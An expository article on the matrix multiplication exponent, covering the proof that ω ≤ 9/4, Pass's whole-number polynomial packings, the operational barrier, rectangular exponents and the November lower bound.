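Every spectral point φ gives a lower bound on the number of multiplications needed. The first two rules give r separate multiplications the value r, so if r multiplications suffice for T, then φ(T) ≤ r by the fourth rule. For example, the value 4 for multiplying 2×2 matrices implies ω ≥ 2, because log₂4 = 2.

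By Strassen's duality theorem, if φ(T) ≤ φ(S) for every spectral point φ, then the nth power of T reduces to the nth power of S, apart from an extra factor that grows more slowly than any exponential in n. So ω is the largest value of log₂φ(⟨2,2,2⟩) over all spectral points.

We can therefore prove ω ≤ 9/4 without constructing an algorithm, by showing that no spectral point assigns more than 2^(9/4) to ⟨2,2,2⟩. By the third rule, this is the same as showing that none assigns more than 2⁹ = 512 to ⟨16,16,16⟩. If so, duality guarantees that one can multiply nested 16×16 matrices using about 512 multiplications per level. Nobody knows whether the spectral points constructed so far are all of them, but the theorem is still useful because the proof uses only the four rules.

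Each degeneration of polynomial products gives an inequality that every spectral point must satisfy. The rules for spectral points cover degenerations as well as exact restrictions, because the errors in a degeneration do not matter for large powers.

### One number for how much a tensor is worth

A spectral point can treat the three legs of a tensor differently, which complicates the calculation. Doğan and colleagues replaced the spectral points with a single measure that treats all legs alike. It builds on a quantity that Coppersmith and Winograd introduced, the value of a tensor:

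1. Take T with its legs in all six possible orders and form the tensor product of the six versions. Then take the N-th power of the result.
2. Extract s independent products of k×k matrices from it. One may borrow c products of d×d matrices to help, but these count against the total.
3. Compute (s·k^ω / (c·d^ω))^(1/(6N)). The value V(T) is the upper limit of the numbers one can get in this way.

The quantity w(T) = V(T)^(3/ω) is convenient because it equals abc for a matrix product ⟨a,b,c⟩, which is the number of multiplications in the schoolbook method. So w(T) measures the value of a tensor T as a number of schoolbook multiplications, grouped into matrix products.

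If r multiplications suffice to compute T, even approximately, then V(T) ≤ r, and hence w(T) ≤ r^(3/ω). Otherwise one could compute matrix products with fewer multiplications than Schönhage's inequality allows.

The crucial property concerns a group T of problems T₁, …, Tₘ that share one factor. Its worth is at least the sum of theirs:

w(T) ≥ w(T₁) + … + w(Tₘ).

The proof uses the separation lemma:

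1. The N-th power of T is again a group with one shared factor. It has mᴺ members, one for each way of choosing a problem at each of the N positions.
2. Keep only the members in which T₁ occurs N₁ times, T₂ occurs N₂ times, and so on. These are all the same problem with its parts in a different order. Let Q be their number.
3. Separate them. Fewer than 2Q copies of the N-th power give Q independent problems, each with Q second inputs. The second inputs multiply the value of each problem by Q^(ω/3), so 2Q·V(T)ᴺ ≥ Q·Q^(ω/3)·V(T₁)^N₁ ⋯ V(Tₘ)^Nₘ.
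4. Cancel the Q on both sides and raise everything to the power 3/ω. Up to a constant, w(T)ᴺ is at least Q·w(T₁)^N₁ ⋯ w(Tₘ)^Nₘ.
5. Add this up over all choices of N₁, …, Nₘ. By the multinomial theorem, the right-hand sides add up to (w(T₁) + … + w(Tₘ))ᴺ. The number of choices grows only like a power of N, so it disappears when one takes N-th roots, and so does the constant.

It follows that if r multiplications are enough for a group of matrix products that share one factor and contain w schoolbook multiplications in total, then w^(ω/3) ≤ r. For P(2,4), w = 6 and r = 5, so ω ≤ 3·log 5 / log 6, or about 2.695, which is already well below Strassen's 1969 bound of 2.807.

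### Where the power 4/3 comes from

Write w(a,b) for the worth of P(a,b). The ingredients now become five statements about this function:

- **Matrix products:** w(1,b) = b.
- **Symmetry:** w(a,b) = w(b,a), since it does not matter which polynomial comes first.
- **Concavity:** w(a,b−1) + w(a,b+1) ≤ 2·w(a,b).
- **Tripling:** 3·w(a,a) ≤ w(a,4a−1).
- **Cost:** w(a,a) ≤ (2a−1)^(3/ω).

The question is how fast w(a,a) must grow as the polynomials get longer. Fix the first polynomial at a coefficients and lengthen the second one step at a time. By tripling, w rises from w(a,a) to at least three times that amount by the time the second polynomial has 4a − 1 coefficients. This is a rise of at least 2·w(a,a) over 3a − 1 steps. Concavity means that the steps never get bigger as one goes along, so the first step is at least as large as the average:

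w(a,a+1) ≥ (1 + 2/(3a−1))·w(a,a).

Adding one coefficient to the second polynomial thus increases w by a fraction of at least about 2/3 · 1/a. By symmetry, one can then lengthen the first polynomial in the same way, and this gives

w(a+1,a+1) ≥ (1 + 2/(3a))·w(a,a+1).

The two steps together increase w by a fraction of about (4/3)/a. A function that grows by this fraction whenever a increases by 1 grows like a^(4/3), just as a² grows by a fraction of about 2/a. Starting from w(1,1) = 1, Doğan and colleagues multiply the exact factors and obtain w(a,a) ≥ a^(4/3) for every a.

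So the power is twice 2/3, because there are two polynomials to lengthen and tripling adds 2 units of worth over a length of about 3a. The third product, the one in the gap, is essential. With only the two ordinary products, w would double over a length of about 2a, so each polynomial would contribute 1/2 instead of 2/3. Then w(a,a) would only have to grow like a, and the argument would give no bound better than ω ≤ 3. Using more than three products does not help in this calculation. For instance, five products of the same size need a length of about 7a and add 4 units over 6a, which is the same rate.

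Combining the lower bound on w with the cost gives

a^(4/3) ≤ w(a,a) ≤ (2a−1)^(3/ω).

This has to hold for every a. If 3/ω were smaller than 4/3, the left side would exceed the right side for large enough a. Therefore 4/3 ≤ 3/ω, which gives **ω ≤ 9/4**.

Each fixed length a also gives a bound of its own, which one gets by using the exact product of the growth factors in place of a^(4/3):

| Coefficients in each polynomial, a | Lower bound on w(a,a) | Cost, 2a − 1 | Resulting bound on ω |
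|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.33 | 3 | 2.7375 |
| 3 | 6.22 | 5 | 2.6412 |
| 10 | 34.6 | 19 | 2.4927 |
| 100 | 776 | 199 | 2.3864 |
| 200 | 1,960 | 399 | 2.3701 |
| 1,000,000 | 168 million | 1,999,999 | 2.2982 |

The first row is the worked example with four copies of P(2,2), where each copy was worth 10/3. With 200 coefficients the bound is already below the best from the laser method, about 2.3712. After that it approaches 9/4 very slowly, because multiplying the polynomials takes about 2a multiplications and the effect of the factor of 2 on the bound shrinks only like 1/log a.

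The version with spectral points ends the same way. Amanov and colleagues multiply the values that a spectral point assigns to P(a,a) in the six orders of its legs. If the spectral point assigns 2^τ to ⟨2,2,2⟩, this product is at least a^(8τ/3) and at most (2a−1)⁶. Hence 8τ/3 ≤ 6, so again τ ≤ 9/4. Weighting the three legs differently in the same argument gives bounds for non-square matrices.

### How this differs from the laser method

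The laser method and OpenAI's proof both start from a tensor that takes few multiplications to compute because its parts overlap, and both must turn these parts into independent matrix products. The laser method deletes variables until the surviving parts share nothing. OpenAI's proof keeps the overlapping parts and uses extra copies of the whole tensor to separate them. The extra copies increase the number of multiplications by a factor of less than 2, however large a power of the tensor is used, so they don't affect the exponent.

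A tensor that Strassen himself used in the 1980s shows how much this matters. It takes a list f₁, …, f_q, multiplies every entry by a number y, and also forms the inner product of the list with a second list z₁, …, z_q. The two tasks contain 2q multiplications, but q + 1 are enough:

- Compute mᵢ = fᵢ(y + εzᵢ) for each i. As ε vanishes, this becomes fᵢy.
- Compute m₀ = (f₁ + … + f_q)·y.
- Then (m₁ + … + m_q − m₀)/ε is exactly the inner product.

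From this tensor, the laser method gives 4·q^ω ≤ (q+1)³. The best choice is q = 5, which gives ω < 2.48, Strassen's 1986 record. The new rule gives (2q)^(ω/3) ≤ q + 1, or 2^ω·q^ω ≤ (q+1)³. The best choice is then q = 3, which gives ω ≤ 3·log 4 / log 6 < 2.32112. A scheme with four multiplications, known for about forty years, therefore beats every earlier bound obtained from the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor.

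The two inequalities differ only in the first factor, which is 4 = 2² for the laser method and 2^ω for the new rule. The same difference appears with any number of parts. If Q equal parts share a factor, combining the three possible choices of the shared leg makes the parts fit together like the entries in a product of Q×Q matrices. The laser method breaks this outer product into about Q² independent pieces, whereas the separation lemma preserves its full worth, Q^ω. The two methods would be equally good if ω were 2. Xie lists the underlying inequality, as the "shared-leg entropy inequality", among the reusable tools in OpenAI's October release.

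The new proof lets the polynomials grow instead of starting from one fixed tensor, and it has no numerical parameters to tune. Letting them grow takes the proof past the irreversibility barrier, which for P(a,a) drops towards 2 as a increases. However, Amanov and colleagues proved that these particular ingredients cannot give a bound below 9/4.

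## Can the 9/4 algorithm be written down, and could its method do better?

Strassen's 1969 algorithm is an identity that fits on half a page. OpenAI's October proof shows only that fast algorithms exist and contains no such identity. Writing one down requires a specific size v and an identity that multiplies v×v matrices with r products, where log r / log v is close to 9/4.

Explicit algorithms followed within the month. Amir Shpilka published one on October 27, 2026, together with an exposition of OpenAI's proof. Three days later, Rafael Pass of Cornell Tech published another in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. His construction uses neither spectral points nor duality and works with whole numbers throughout.

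### Five results from three products

A polynomial packing obtains many polynomial products from fewer. Before and after the multiplications, one may add coefficients and multiply them by constants.

For a small example, let f = f₀ + f₁t. Suppose we want four multiples of f, namely fp₁, fp₂, fp₃ and fp₄, where the p's are numbers, and also the inner product f₀q₁ + f₁q₀. Together these contain 10 multiplications. Pass's method encodes the inputs in three polynomials with two coefficients each:

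- E₁ = p₁ + (εq₀ − p₂)t
- E₂ = p₂ + (εq₁ − p₃)t
- E₃ = p₃ − p₄t

Now multiply each by f, shift the second result by one place and the third by two, and add them up. The terms with p₂ and p₃ cancel, which leaves f·(p₁ + εq₀t + εq₁t² − p₄t³). The coefficients of this sum are

- f₀p₁
- f₁p₁ + εf₀q₀
- ε(f₀q₁ + f₁q₀)
- −f₀p₄ + εf₁q₁
- −f₁p₄

As ε goes to 0, the first two approach fp₁. The middle one, divided by ε, is exactly the inner product. The other multiples can then be found one at a time. fE₁ is fp₁ − t·fp₂ plus an error that goes to 0, so it gives fp₂. Then fE₂ gives fp₃, and fE₃ gives fp₄.

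Each of the three products takes 3 multiplications, so 9 multiplications compute what would otherwise take 10. Amanov and colleagues reach the same exchange through several trades that require borrowing a fourth copy of P(2,2).

In general, f has a coefficients, and there are c + 1 polynomials P₁, …, P_(c+1) with b coefficients each. The encoded inputs are Eⱼ = Pⱼ − tPⱼ₊₁, and the shifted sum telescopes to fP₁ − t^c·fP_(c+1). The first product ends at position a + b − 2, and the second starts at position c. If c is at least a + 2b − 1, at least b positions between them are empty.

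Pass fills the empty space with part of one more product, fQ. He adds one coefficient of εQ to each Eⱼ, at a position that Eⱼ already uses, so no polynomial gets longer. The b middle coefficients of fQ then appear in the gap, multiplied by ε. This "middle product" is P(a,b) with its second and third legs exchanged, the same problem that fills the gap in OpenAI's tripling. The packing therefore gives c + 2 results from c polynomial multiplications.

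Without Q, the packing would give c + 1 results from c products, but each encoded polynomial has b + 1 coefficients instead of b, which would cancel the gain. With Q, and with a = b = L and c = 3L, the number of results is 1 + 2/c times the number of products, while the encoded polynomials are 1 + 3/c times as long as the originals.

Shifting each product by h places instead of one also lets c stay fixed while the polynomials grow. The condition becomes c·h ≥ a + 2b − 1, and when c = 1 the packing is exactly OpenAI's tripling.

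### More variables, more gain

A gain of 1 + 2/c is small, and turning the packing into a matrix algorithm introduces constant factors that would outweigh it. Pass amplifies the gain by using polynomials in several variables.

For this he needs a second version of the packing, which he gets by exchanging the right input with the output. The exchange turns full products into middle products and vice versa, so c middle products also give c + 1 middle products and one full product. With two variables x and y, he arranges (c + 2)² polynomials in a square table, then applies the original packing in x to each column and the exchanged version in y to each row. This gives (c + 2)² results from c² products. With 2d variables, it gives (c + 2)^(2d) results from c^(2d) products.

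Some of these results are unusable, because repeating the procedure requires results of the same form as the computed products, which are full in x and middle in y. For c = 4, 16 products give 36 results. Of these results, 25 have the right form, and one more has it after swapping x and y. The other ten are full in both variables or middle in both, so Pass discards them. With 2d variables, at least 1/(d + 1) of the results remain. This loss is small compared with the gain, which grows exponentially in d.

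### Shrinking all three matrix dimensions

The w remaining results still share their left factor. Pass separates them by interpolation:

1. Encode the desired left factors f₁, …, f_w in one polynomial A(s) with A(i) = fᵢ.
2. Each fᵢ is to multiply w polynomials gᵢⱼ. Encode these in a polynomial Bᵢ(s) with Bᵢ(i + εj) = gᵢⱼ.
3. The product A(s)·Bᵢ(s) has degree at most 2w − 2 in s, so its values at 2w − 1 points determine it. At each point k, all the products A(k)·Bᵢ(k) share the factor A(k), so one run of the packing computes them all.
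4. Evaluate the result at s = i + εj. As ε vanishes, A(i + εj) becomes fᵢ, and the product becomes fᵢ·gᵢⱼ.

The points i + εj are distinct, so Bᵢ can take a different value at each, but all are so close to i that A hardly changes. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, proposed these points after Pass prompted it to prove the step using a decoding method for error-correcting codes.

The polynomials gᵢⱼ for one i form a matrix with one row and w columns. The packing computes w products of this shape from 2w − 1 products with u = c^(2d) columns. For large d, w is much bigger than u, so the number of columns shrinks by a factor of w/u while the number of products less than doubles.

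Exchanging the roles of the two inputs gives a version that shrinks the number of rows. Exchanging the roles of the left input and the output gives one that shrinks the inner dimension, which the two matrices share. The tensor product of these two versions and the original shrinks all three dimensions at once, and the number of products grows by a factor of less than 2³ = 8.

So far only the right polynomials have become longer, and the saving would eventually run out if the left ones stayed short. But the combined problem contains all the roles equally often, so swapping the two lengths only renames variables. A second step can therefore lengthen the other polynomials. Together, the two steps form a round, which

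- shrinks the side of the matrices by a factor of (w/u)², or roughly (1 + 2/c)^(4d),
- multiplies the number of products by 64,
- lengthens the polynomials by a factor of about 1 + 3/(c−1).

Pass starts with ordinary matrices, whose entries are polynomials of length 1, and repeats the round until the matrices have a fixed small size. Interpolation then computes the remaining products of long polynomials. They have 6d variables, so each round makes this last stage (1 + 3/(c−1))^(6d) times more expensive. The exponent is the logarithm of the cost per round divided by the logarithm of the shrinkage. For large d the factor of 64 no longer matters, and any exponent above

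(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c−1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

is possible. These are some values:

| c | Results per product in one variable, 1 + 2/c | Threshold for the exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.667 | 2.691 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.367 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 2.261 |
| 1,000 | 1.002 | 2.2511 |

The packing with c = 3 beats Strassen's 1969 exponent, and c = 10 is the smallest value that beats the August 2026 exponent of 2.371177. For large c, the two logarithms are close to 3/c and 2/c, so the threshold tends to (3/2)·(3/2) = 9/4.

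Choosing an exponent above 9/4 fixes the size v, the number r and all the coefficients of the identity. The coefficients are fractions. Multiplying them by a common denominator Δ gives an identity for Δ times the product, and the algorithm divides by Δ at every level of the recursion, always without remainder. It therefore uses only whole numbers. If the input entries have B bits, all intermediate numbers have at most a constant multiple of B + log n bits. OpenAI's October theorem, by contrast, counts operations on exact complex numbers, which a computer cannot store in general. The whole-number algorithm is still "galactic", meaning that it saves time only on matrices far too large ever to occur.

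Pass's method also works with other families of products in place of polynomial multiplication. For each family, the exponent depends on the ratio of the logarithm of the extra work to the logarithm of the gain. This ratio tends to 3/2 for polynomials. A family with a ratio of 4/3 would give exponent 2, but ω is 9/4, so no such family exists.

### From the complex numbers to every field

OpenAI's October proof relies on roots of unity (numbers with some power equal to 1) that many fields lack. In the integers modulo 5, for example, the only fifth root of 1 is 1 itself.

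On October 7, one day after OpenAI released its manuscript, Sela Navot, Kunal Marwaha, and Amanov and colleagues each released a repaired proof that covers every field. They wrote these proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

Lü (2026) gave a written argument, dated October 9, in *Polynomial Separation of a Shared Tensor Leg and Matrix Multiplication*. Lü encodes the separate inputs in one polynomial and then examines that polynomial very close to one point at a time, where it is almost constant. Pass used this idea later that month. Lü's argument requires enough different numbers in the field but no roots of unity. It separates M problems using 2M − 1 copies of the group instead of OpenAI's 5M, but this does not lower the exponent.

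Lü also checked the rest of the proof for hidden divisions. The tripling step, for example, gives three problems a weight of 1/3 each. This causes no problem modulo 3, because the weights are real numbers used only to compare the values of spectral points, not elements of the field. Lü's theorem covers all algebraically closed fields, in which every non-constant polynomial has a root. Amanov and colleagues' version also covers finite fields directly. On October 14, Zhou and Wang released a Lean proof for every associative ring, a kind of number system in which division may be impossible, as in the integers.

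### What the laser method was missing

Baitian Li of Columbia University traced the advance to a difficulty that Strassen met in the 1980s. In *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, Li looks at the square of Strassen's tensor. The square has four pieces, two of which contribute to the same q×q table of outputs. In row i and column j, one piece contributes a product xᵢyⱼ, where x belongs to the first input and y to the second. The other contributes a product yᵢxⱼ, whose variables are different from those in the first piece.

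If the inputs came in the same order in both pieces, they would combine into the product of a q×2 matrix and a 2×q matrix. Swapping rows and columns in one piece does not help, because that also swaps them in the shared table, which must stay unchanged for the other piece. Coppersmith and Winograd called such indices "schizophrenic".

Li's "untwisting lemma" shows that the pieces can merge after all for large powers. If q pieces share a leg and are all copies of one tensor T up to relabelling, together they are asymptotically at least as useful as T combined with an inner product of length q. OpenAI's September manuscript, with the bound 2.258, already contained essentially this lemma. Its main example was the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor with q = 1, which multiplies two polynomials with three coefficients each and drops all terms from t³ up. The October manuscript keeps those terms and lets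 the number of coefficients grow.

Li's proof of the lemma is a variant of the laser method. It multiplies each block of the tensor by a power of a parameter λ, where the exponent is a square. As λ goes to zero, only the blocks with exponent zero remain. Li's version allows these blocks to overlap on one leg, while Strassen's original makes them disjoint on all three.

### The operational barrier

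Pass's packings and OpenAI's proof arrive at the same number, 9/4. Amanov and colleagues proved that this is the best their ingredients can do, a result they call an operational barrier. It covers every way of combining

- the identity of P(1,b) with the matrix product ⟨1,1,b⟩,
- interpolation,
- the separation of problems that share a factor,
- the concavity trade,
- the tripling degeneration.

One may apply these steps in any order and any number of times, combine them by direct sums and tensor products, reorder the legs, and apply a trade or a tripling to only some members of a group. The barrier also covers reductions that hold only for large powers and limits of infinitely many bounds.

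The proof assigns a number F to every expression that one can build from polynomial products. For P(a,b) with a ≤ b, it is

F = ((3a−1)/2)^(1/4) · ((a+2b−1)/2)^(3/4).

F stays the same when the legs are reordered, adds over direct sums, and multiplies over tensor products. For a group of problems with a shared factor, the values of F^(4/3) add instead. So F is r for r separate multiplications, b^(3/4) for P(1,b), and n^(9/4) for n×n matrix multiplication.

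The remaining check is that no allowed step increases the value. Interpolation satisfies this because F is (3a−1)/2 for P(a,a), which is at most 2a − 1, the number of multiplications interpolation uses. For the concavity trade, when a is fixed and b ≥ a, F^(4/3) grows by the same amount each time b increases by 1, so trading two equal lengths for a longer and a shorter one leaves the total unchanged. For tripling, F^(4/3) for P(a, 3b+a−1) is three times that for P(a,b). When b is smaller than a, these steps can lower the value but never raise it. A short calculation with Hölder's inequality shows that the separation step doesn't increase the value either.

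So if some combination of the steps turns r multiplications into an n×n matrix product, then n^(9/4) ≤ r. The same limit applies to Pass's packing. For a ≤ b and c·h = a + 2b − 1, its c products and its c + 2 results have the same total of F^(4/3).

Earlier in October, two projects on GitHub had used a similar function to show that the spectral analysis for square matrices was optimal. Amanov and colleagues' barrier is stronger because it applies to any combination of the ingredients.

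Like the barriers for the laser method, this is not a lower bound on all algorithms. F is defined for expressions, which are recipes for building a tensor, and the proof shows only that the listed steps never increase F. A reduction not on the list might increase it.

Because of the barrier, a further reduction can improve on 9/4 only if it increases F. Strassen's conversion of an n×n matrix product into about 3n²/4 separate multiplications does not increase F, because 3n²/4 is less than n^(9/4).

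A lower bound that holds for all algorithms requires a function that no reduction between tensors can increase, such as a spectral point. Amanov and colleagues pointed out that ω = 9/4 would follow if F agreed with a spectral point on polynomial and matrix products, but they did not know whether it did. So in October a missing ingredient might still have given an exponent below 9/4, a possibility that OpenAI's lower bound ruled out on November 24.

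## What is the cost when the matrices are not square?

The exponent 9/4 applies to square matrices. Many algorithms, including some for shortest paths and linear programming, instead multiply a tall, narrow matrix by a short, wide one. Such a product can take far fewer operations relative to the size of the output. For example, multiplying an n×√n matrix by a √n×n matrix takes about n² operations, and the result has n² entries. Uznański proved this in *Rectangular matrix multiplication from polynomial products* (2026) on October 9, one week after the date of OpenAI's upper-bound manuscript.

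### The rectangular exponent

The rectangular exponent ω(a,b,c) is the exponent for multiplying an n^a×n^b matrix by an n^b×n^c matrix. If n^a is not a whole number, one rounds it up. As with ω, the definition allows arbitrarily small extra powers of n. For square matrices, ω(1,1,1) = ω.

The exponent doesn't depend on the order of a, b and c, because reordering the legs of a matrix multiplication tensor permutes its three dimensions and leaves its rank unchanged. For example, multiplying an n×n matrix by an n×m matrix has the same exponent as multiplying an n×m matrix by an m×n matrix, which *Faster Algorithms for Rectangular Matrix Multiplication* (2012) called well known. So we can assume that a ≥ b ≥ c.

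A circuit has to use every input entry and produce every output entry, so the sizes of the matrices give a lower bound on ω(a,b,c). The two inputs and the output have n^(a+b), n^(b+c) and n^(a+c) entries in some order, so if a ≥ b ≥ c, then ω(a,b,c) is at least a + b. The schoolbook method gives an upper bound of a + b + c.

The number α is the largest k for which multiplying an n×n^k matrix by an n^k×n matrix takes about n² operations, which matches this lower bound. α equals 1 if and only if ω equals 2. Before autumn 2026, researchers knew only that α lies between 0.321334 and 1, according to *Dual matrix multiplication exponent*, a page in an online collection of mathematical constants.

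The lower bounds on α developed as follows. The last column gives n^α for n = 10,000, as a rough idea of how wide the narrow side of the matrices could be:

| When | Who | α is at least | n^α for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Don Coppersmith | 0.172 | 5 |
| by 2012 | Coppersmith again | 0.29462 | 15 |
| 2023 | Vassilevska Williams and colleagues, with the laser method | 0.321334 | 19 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, over the complex numbers | 0.465 | 72 |
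| October 2026 | Uznański | 0.5 | 100 |

### The upper bounds

For a ≥ b ≥ c > 0, Uznański's theorem has two cases:

- If c(a+b) ≤ ab, then ω(a,b,c) = a + b.
- If c(a+b) > ab, then ω(a,b,c) ≤ (ab+bc+ca)²/(4abc).

When c(a+b) ≤ ab, the result is exact because the upper bound equals the lower bound set by the size of the largest matrix. This condition is equivalent to 1/c ≥ 1/a + 1/b, so it holds when the shortest dimension is short enough compared with the other two.

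Multiplying out the formula for the other case shows how far it lies above the size bound:

(ab+bc+ca)²/(4abc) = a + b + (c(a+b) − ab)²/(4abc).

The extra term is zero when c(a+b) = ab, so the two cases join without a jump. Here are some examples:

- **Square matrices, (1,1,1).** Here c(a+b) = 2 and ab = 1, so the second formula applies. It gives 3²/4 = 9/4, or 1/4 more than the size bound.
- **An n×√n matrix times a √n×n matrix.** In descending order the exponents are 1, 1 and 1/2. Both c(a+b) and ab are 1, so the cost is about n². The schoolbook method takes n^2.5 multiplications.
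- **An n²×n matrix times an n×n² matrix.** The exponents are 2, 2 and 1, and both sides of the condition are 4. The cost is about n⁴, the size of the output, while the schoolbook method takes n⁵. This is the previous example with n² in place of n.
- **An n³×n² matrix times an n²×n matrix.** Here c(a+b) = 5 is less than ab = 6, so the cost is about n⁵. The largest matrix is now an input, with n⁵ entries, and the output has only n⁴.

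The shape that appears most often in applications is an n×n^k matrix times an n^k×n matrix. If k is at most 1, the exponents in descending order are 1, 1 and k, and the condition c(a+b) ≤ ab becomes 2k ≤ 1. So the exponent is exactly 2 for every k up to 1/2, which proves α ≥ 1/2. For larger k, the second formula gives

ω(1,k,1) ≤ (2k+1)²/(4k) = 1 + k + 1/(4k).

The same expression holds for k > 1, because the formula does not depend on the order of the exponents. As k grows, the extra term 1/(4k) shrinks, and the cost approaches the size of the inputs, n^(1+k).

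### Why the square bound is not enough

OpenAI's October proof bounds ω with spectral points, which assign consistent values to tensors. A spectral point gives the tensor ⟨A,B,C⟩ the value A^p·B^q·C^r, where p, q and r lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the spectral point. By Strassen's duality theorem, ω(a,b,c) is the maximum of ap + bq + cr over all spectral points.

For square matrices only the sum p + q + r matters, and the October proof shows that it is at most 9/4. That bound alone does not determine the exponent for other shapes. In the example with √n, the quantity to bound is p + q/2 + r. A sum of 9/4 would still allow p = r = 1 and q = 1/4, which gives an exponent of 2.125 instead of 2.

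OpenAI's argument for square matrices averages over the orders of the three legs, which removes the differences between p, q and r. Uznański keeps the legs apart. His restriction on the three numbers is easiest to state with angles. Write p = cos²θ₁, q = cos²θ₂ and r = cos²θ₃, with each angle between 0° and 90°. Then

θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ ≥ 90°.

If all three angles are 30°, p, q and r each equal 3/4 and add up to 9/4. But if p = r = 1, two of the angles are zero. The third must be 90°, so q = 0 and the exponent is 2.

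The angle rule comes from the growth of polynomial products. Take two long polynomials of equal length and make both 1 percent longer. In the limit of long polynomials, the value of their product under a given spectral point also rises by 1 percent. On the other hand, the concavity and tripling steps of the October proof set a minimum for what each lengthening contributes. Lengthening one polynomial adds at least p/(1+d) percent, and lengthening the other adds at least q/(1+e) percent, so

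p/(1+d) + q/(1+e) ≤ 1.

The numbers d and e are offsets between 0 and 1. There are six offsets, two for each leg, and tripling forces each leg's two offsets to add up to at most 1. In the symmetric case, p and q are equal and both offsets are 1/2. The inequality then becomes 4p/3 ≤ 1, or p ≤ 3/4, which gives the square bound again. Uznański gets the full angle rule by using polynomials of unequal length and combining the inequalities for all three pairs of legs.

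Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Rank of Weighted Graph Tensors via Completely Positive Bounds*, gives a related inequality that leads quickly to the formula. For all numbers x, y, z ≥ 0,

4(xy·p + xz·q + yz·r) ≤ (x+y+z)².

To bound ap + bq + cr, let xy = a, xz = b and yz = c. Then x = √(ab/c), y = √(ac/b) and z = √(bc/a), so x + y + z = (ab+bc+ca)/√(abc). Squaring this sum and dividing by 4 gives Uznański's second formula.

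If c(a+b) is less than ab, we can get a better bound by first raising c to ab/(a+b), where the formula gives a + b. A larger matrix product takes at least as many operations, so an upper bound for the new shape also holds for the old one. Zhou obtained the inequality while extending the polynomial method to tensors with more than three legs. For matrix multiplication, the best bound this approach gives is Uznański's curve.

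### Credit for the rectangular bounds

Uznański, who works at the company Pathway, wrote that he obtained the note, its proofs and its analysis entirely through OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6.1. He read and analyzed the text and takes full responsibility for it, but claims no credit. The note takes the two ways of splitting polynomial products from OpenAI's October manuscript and adds the extension to matrices with unequal sides.

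Uznański proved his result over the complex numbers, and it also holds over every field of characteristic zero, where repeatedly adding 1 to itself never gives 0. Amanov and colleagues credit him with the rectangular bounds and proved them over every field. They also showed that their operational barrier covers rectangular shapes, so no combination of the same ingredients can improve the formula for any a, b and c.

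The theorem came into use quickly. For example, *A Matrix Lee-Sidford Barrier and Faster Semidefinite Programming* (2026) uses the theorem's matrix exponents in its running times.

### Lower bounds after November 24

OpenAI's proof that ω = 9/4 also limits rectangular products. Suppose r multiplications suffice for ⟨a,b,c⟩, where a, b and c are now the actual dimensions. Nesting this scheme with its two reordered versions, as Bini and his co-authors did in 1979, multiplies square matrices of side abc with r³ multiplications. Since ω is 9/4, r³ must be at least (abc)^(9/4), and therefore

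r ≥ (abc)^(3/4).

For square matrices with n rows, this is n^(9/4). *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (Chen, 2026) uses the same bound from OpenAI's manuscript, where it holds for the border rank at every fixed size. For circuits that may also divide, Maier gives the manuscript's bound on the number of multiplications and divisions as n^(9/4)/2, rounded up, for every n ≥ 2.

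The nesting argument gives the exponent bound ω(a,b,c) ≥ 3(a+b+c)/4. For an n×n^k matrix times an n^k×n matrix, the lower bound is 3(2+k)/4, which exceeds 2 when k > 2/3, so α is at most 2/3. Together with Uznański's result, the square theorem places α between 1/2 and 2/3.

The next table compares the bounds for this shape. The lower bound is the larger of the size bound and 3(2+k)/4:

| k | Schoolbook exponent | Upper bound on ω(1,k,1) | Lower bound from matrix sizes and ω = 9/4 |
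|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.0167 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.1125 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.6667 | 2.625 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.125 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.0625 | 5 |

The gap is at most 1/8, at k = 2. These lower bounds use only the value of ω, but OpenAI's manuscript also includes separate corollaries for rectangular shapes. According to Maier, these corollaries give definite values for products with one short dimension, as the main theorem does for square matrices, and the accompanying Lean formalization includes exact statements for rectangular shapes.

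## How does the proof rule out any exponent below 9/4?

OpenAI proves the lower bound by contradiction. The proof assumes an algorithm with an exponent below 9/4 and uses it to shrink networks that check a list for repeated words. A separate theorem sets a minimum size for these networks. Enough rounds of shrinking would take them below that minimum, so no such algorithm can exist.

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that the existence of a lower-bound proof shocked him more than the value 9/4. He had never expected proving any lower bound above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the best-known conjecture in computer science.

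### Lower bounds before November 2026

The bound ω ≥ 2 follows from the simplest spectral points, which count the independent rows of a tensor written as a table. The table for n×n matrices has one row for each entry of A and one column for each pair of entries from B and C. No two rows have a 1 in the same column, because B_jk and C_ik occur together only with A_ij. All n² rows are therefore independent, so multiplying the matrices requires at least n² multiplications.

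This argument, known as flattening, works over every field. It also covers circuits that are not bilinear, since converting them to bilinear form changes the number of operations only by a constant factor, as *Tensor Degenerations for Matrix Multiplication* (2026) explains. But flattening can't give a lower bound above n², because the table has only n² rows.

Other arguments gave somewhat higher lower bounds. For 2×2 matrices, seven multiplications are necessary and sufficient, according to *Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication* (2024). For 3×3 matrices, the best known schemes use 23. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) cites two results from October 2026, which show that at least 21 multiplications are necessary over every field and exactly 23 over the integers modulo 2. For large matrices, Joseph Landsberg improved Bläser's lower bound of 2.5n² to about 3n²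 for the tensor rank.

None of these results raised the lower bound on ω. If multiplying n×n matrices took exactly 3n² operations, the number of operations would be n^2.16 for n = 1000, n^2.08 for n = 1,000,000 and n^2.04 for n = 10¹², and the exponent would tend to 2 as n grows.

Knowing the minimum number of multiplications for one small size doesn't give a lower bound on the exponent either, because applying the best small scheme recursively may not give the best scheme for large matrices. Seven multiplications are optimal for 2×2 matrices, but applying that scheme recursively gives only Strassen's exponent of 2.807, well above 9/4.

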